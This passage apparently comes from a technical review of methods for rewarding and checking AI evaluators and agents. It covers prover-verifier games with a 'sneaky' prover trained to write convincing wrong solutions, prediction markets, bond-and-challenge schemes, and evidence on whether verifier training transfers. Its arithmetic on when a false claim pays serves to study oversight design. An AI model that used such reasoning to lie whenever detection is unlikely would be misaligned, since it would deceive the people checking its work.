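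Prover-verifier games use a different set of rewards. Recchia and colleagues describe a version by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) that trains a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. In outline, there are three rewards:

- The verifier earns more for giving high scores to correct solutions and low scores to incorrect ones.
- A helpful prover earns the verifier's score, but only for correct solutions.
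- A "sneaky" prover earns the verifier's score, but only for incorrect solutions.

The helpful prover scores higher than the dishonest one if the verifier can learn to distinguish sound arguments from the best false ones. If it can't, both provers get similar scores, and the helpful prover gains little reward from making its solutions easier to check. All three rewards depend on the true label, so the designer has to train on problems with known answers and hope that the prover keeps writing checkable solutions to other problems.

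### Waiting for a label or buying one

A designer can also delay the reward until the label arrives, as in the loan example. But outcomes reveal only faults that affect actual use. If nobody enters a date after 2099, the date function will look correct for decades.

Several evaluators can share the work through a prediction market, which rewards each one only for the information it adds. Each evaluator changes the current probability that the function is correct and, when the label arrives, receives the resulting change in the Brier reward. Suppose the current probability is 0.9 and an evaluator lowers it to 0.6. If the function is broken, the reward rises from 0.19 to 0.64, so the evaluator gains 0.45 points. If it is correct, the reward falls from 0.99 to 0.84, so the evaluator loses 0.15. An evaluator that believes the probability is 0.6 expects to gain 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 points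 from this change, while repeating the old probability earns nothing.

If the outcome will never be observed, the designer can settle the market with a later report, such as the verdict of a final reviewer who has more time. Earlier evaluators earn points for predicting that verdict. This works if the final reviewer is honest and better informed. If the reviewer forgets about leap years and approves the date function, an evaluator that noticed the fault and lowered the probability to 0.6 loses 0.15 points.

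*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025), a company white paper, proposes making agents pay for false claims. An agent deposits money as a bond when it submits work, and anyone can challenge the work during a set period. Other participants decide the dispute. If the challenge succeeds, the agent loses its bond and the challenger earns a reward. The judges also deposit bonds, and others can challenge their ruling.

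The agent's expected loss from a false claim is the probability of detection multiplied by the bond. With a bond of 100 and a 5% chance of detection, this is 5, so any false claim that gains the agent more than 5 still pays. If it gains 20, the agent comes out 15 ahead on average. The designer would have to raise the bond above 400 or the chance of detection above 20% to deter it. (This assumes the agent keeps its gain even when caught. If it doesn't, a false claim pays when the gain is above about 5.26.)

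Shi and Joo argue that truth is the only rational outcome if the bond is greater than the cost of a challenge divided by the probability of an error. But this condition only makes challenging profitable and leaves out what the agent gains by lying. They also use one symbol for both the chance that work is wrong and the chance that wrong work is caught, though these can be very different. Suppose 5% of functions are broken, checking one costs 4 and always reveals a fault, and a successful challenger receives the full bond of 100. Checking then earns 0.05 × 100 − 4 = 1 on average, so challengers check everything. If the share of broken functions falls below 4%, checking loses money and challengers stop, which is the verifier's dilemma again.

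Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers regardless of what they find, which would help. But their argument assumes that somebody can detect and demonstrate every error, and they report no experiments. A bond also influences only those who would lose it. For a deployed AI, that is normally the company running it, and the model will behave the same way unless the company retrains or replaces it.

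### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

All of these methods need some tasks where a person or program can recognise a right answer. Designers hope that an evaluator trained on those tasks will also judge well on others, but success in training can't guarantee this, just as it can't guarantee honesty in agents.

The best evidence of transfer beyond code comes from McAleese and colleagues (2024), who had CriticGPT review mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that it deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates CriticGPT's advantage, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and the critiques may have influenced the reviewers. But it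 suggests that training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT something about errors in general.

More recent evidence mostly concerns transfer from one kind of code to another. Mohsin and colleagues trained a verifier with reinforcement learning, which cut its false approvals by over a third on two unfamiliar benchmarks. But on SWE-bench Pro, only 24.7% of the repairs it accepted were correct, compared with 21.0% before training. Many of that benchmark's tasks are broken, so some of the apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. *BuggyMLE* found that training models to repair machine-learning code slightly improved their performance on ordinary programming problems, but concluded that transfer "remains bounded by task paradigm". Learning to repair code may also transfer differently from learning to judge it.

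There is little evidence that the benefits of debate transfer. After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked some people a different question about the same technology. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as transfer, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether debate training works where nobody can verify the answers. Hu and Chong leave for future work whether their trained verifier could supply the reward for training an agent when test results are unavailable.

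Researchers can study this question using tasks whose answers they already know. Kenton and colleagues withheld the true answers to their mathematics problems from debate training and used them only to measure the result. In a similar experiment on code, researchers could remove every example of a calendar fault from an evaluator's training data, use the evaluator to reward an agent that writes date functions, and count how many of the approved functions handle the year 2100 correctly.
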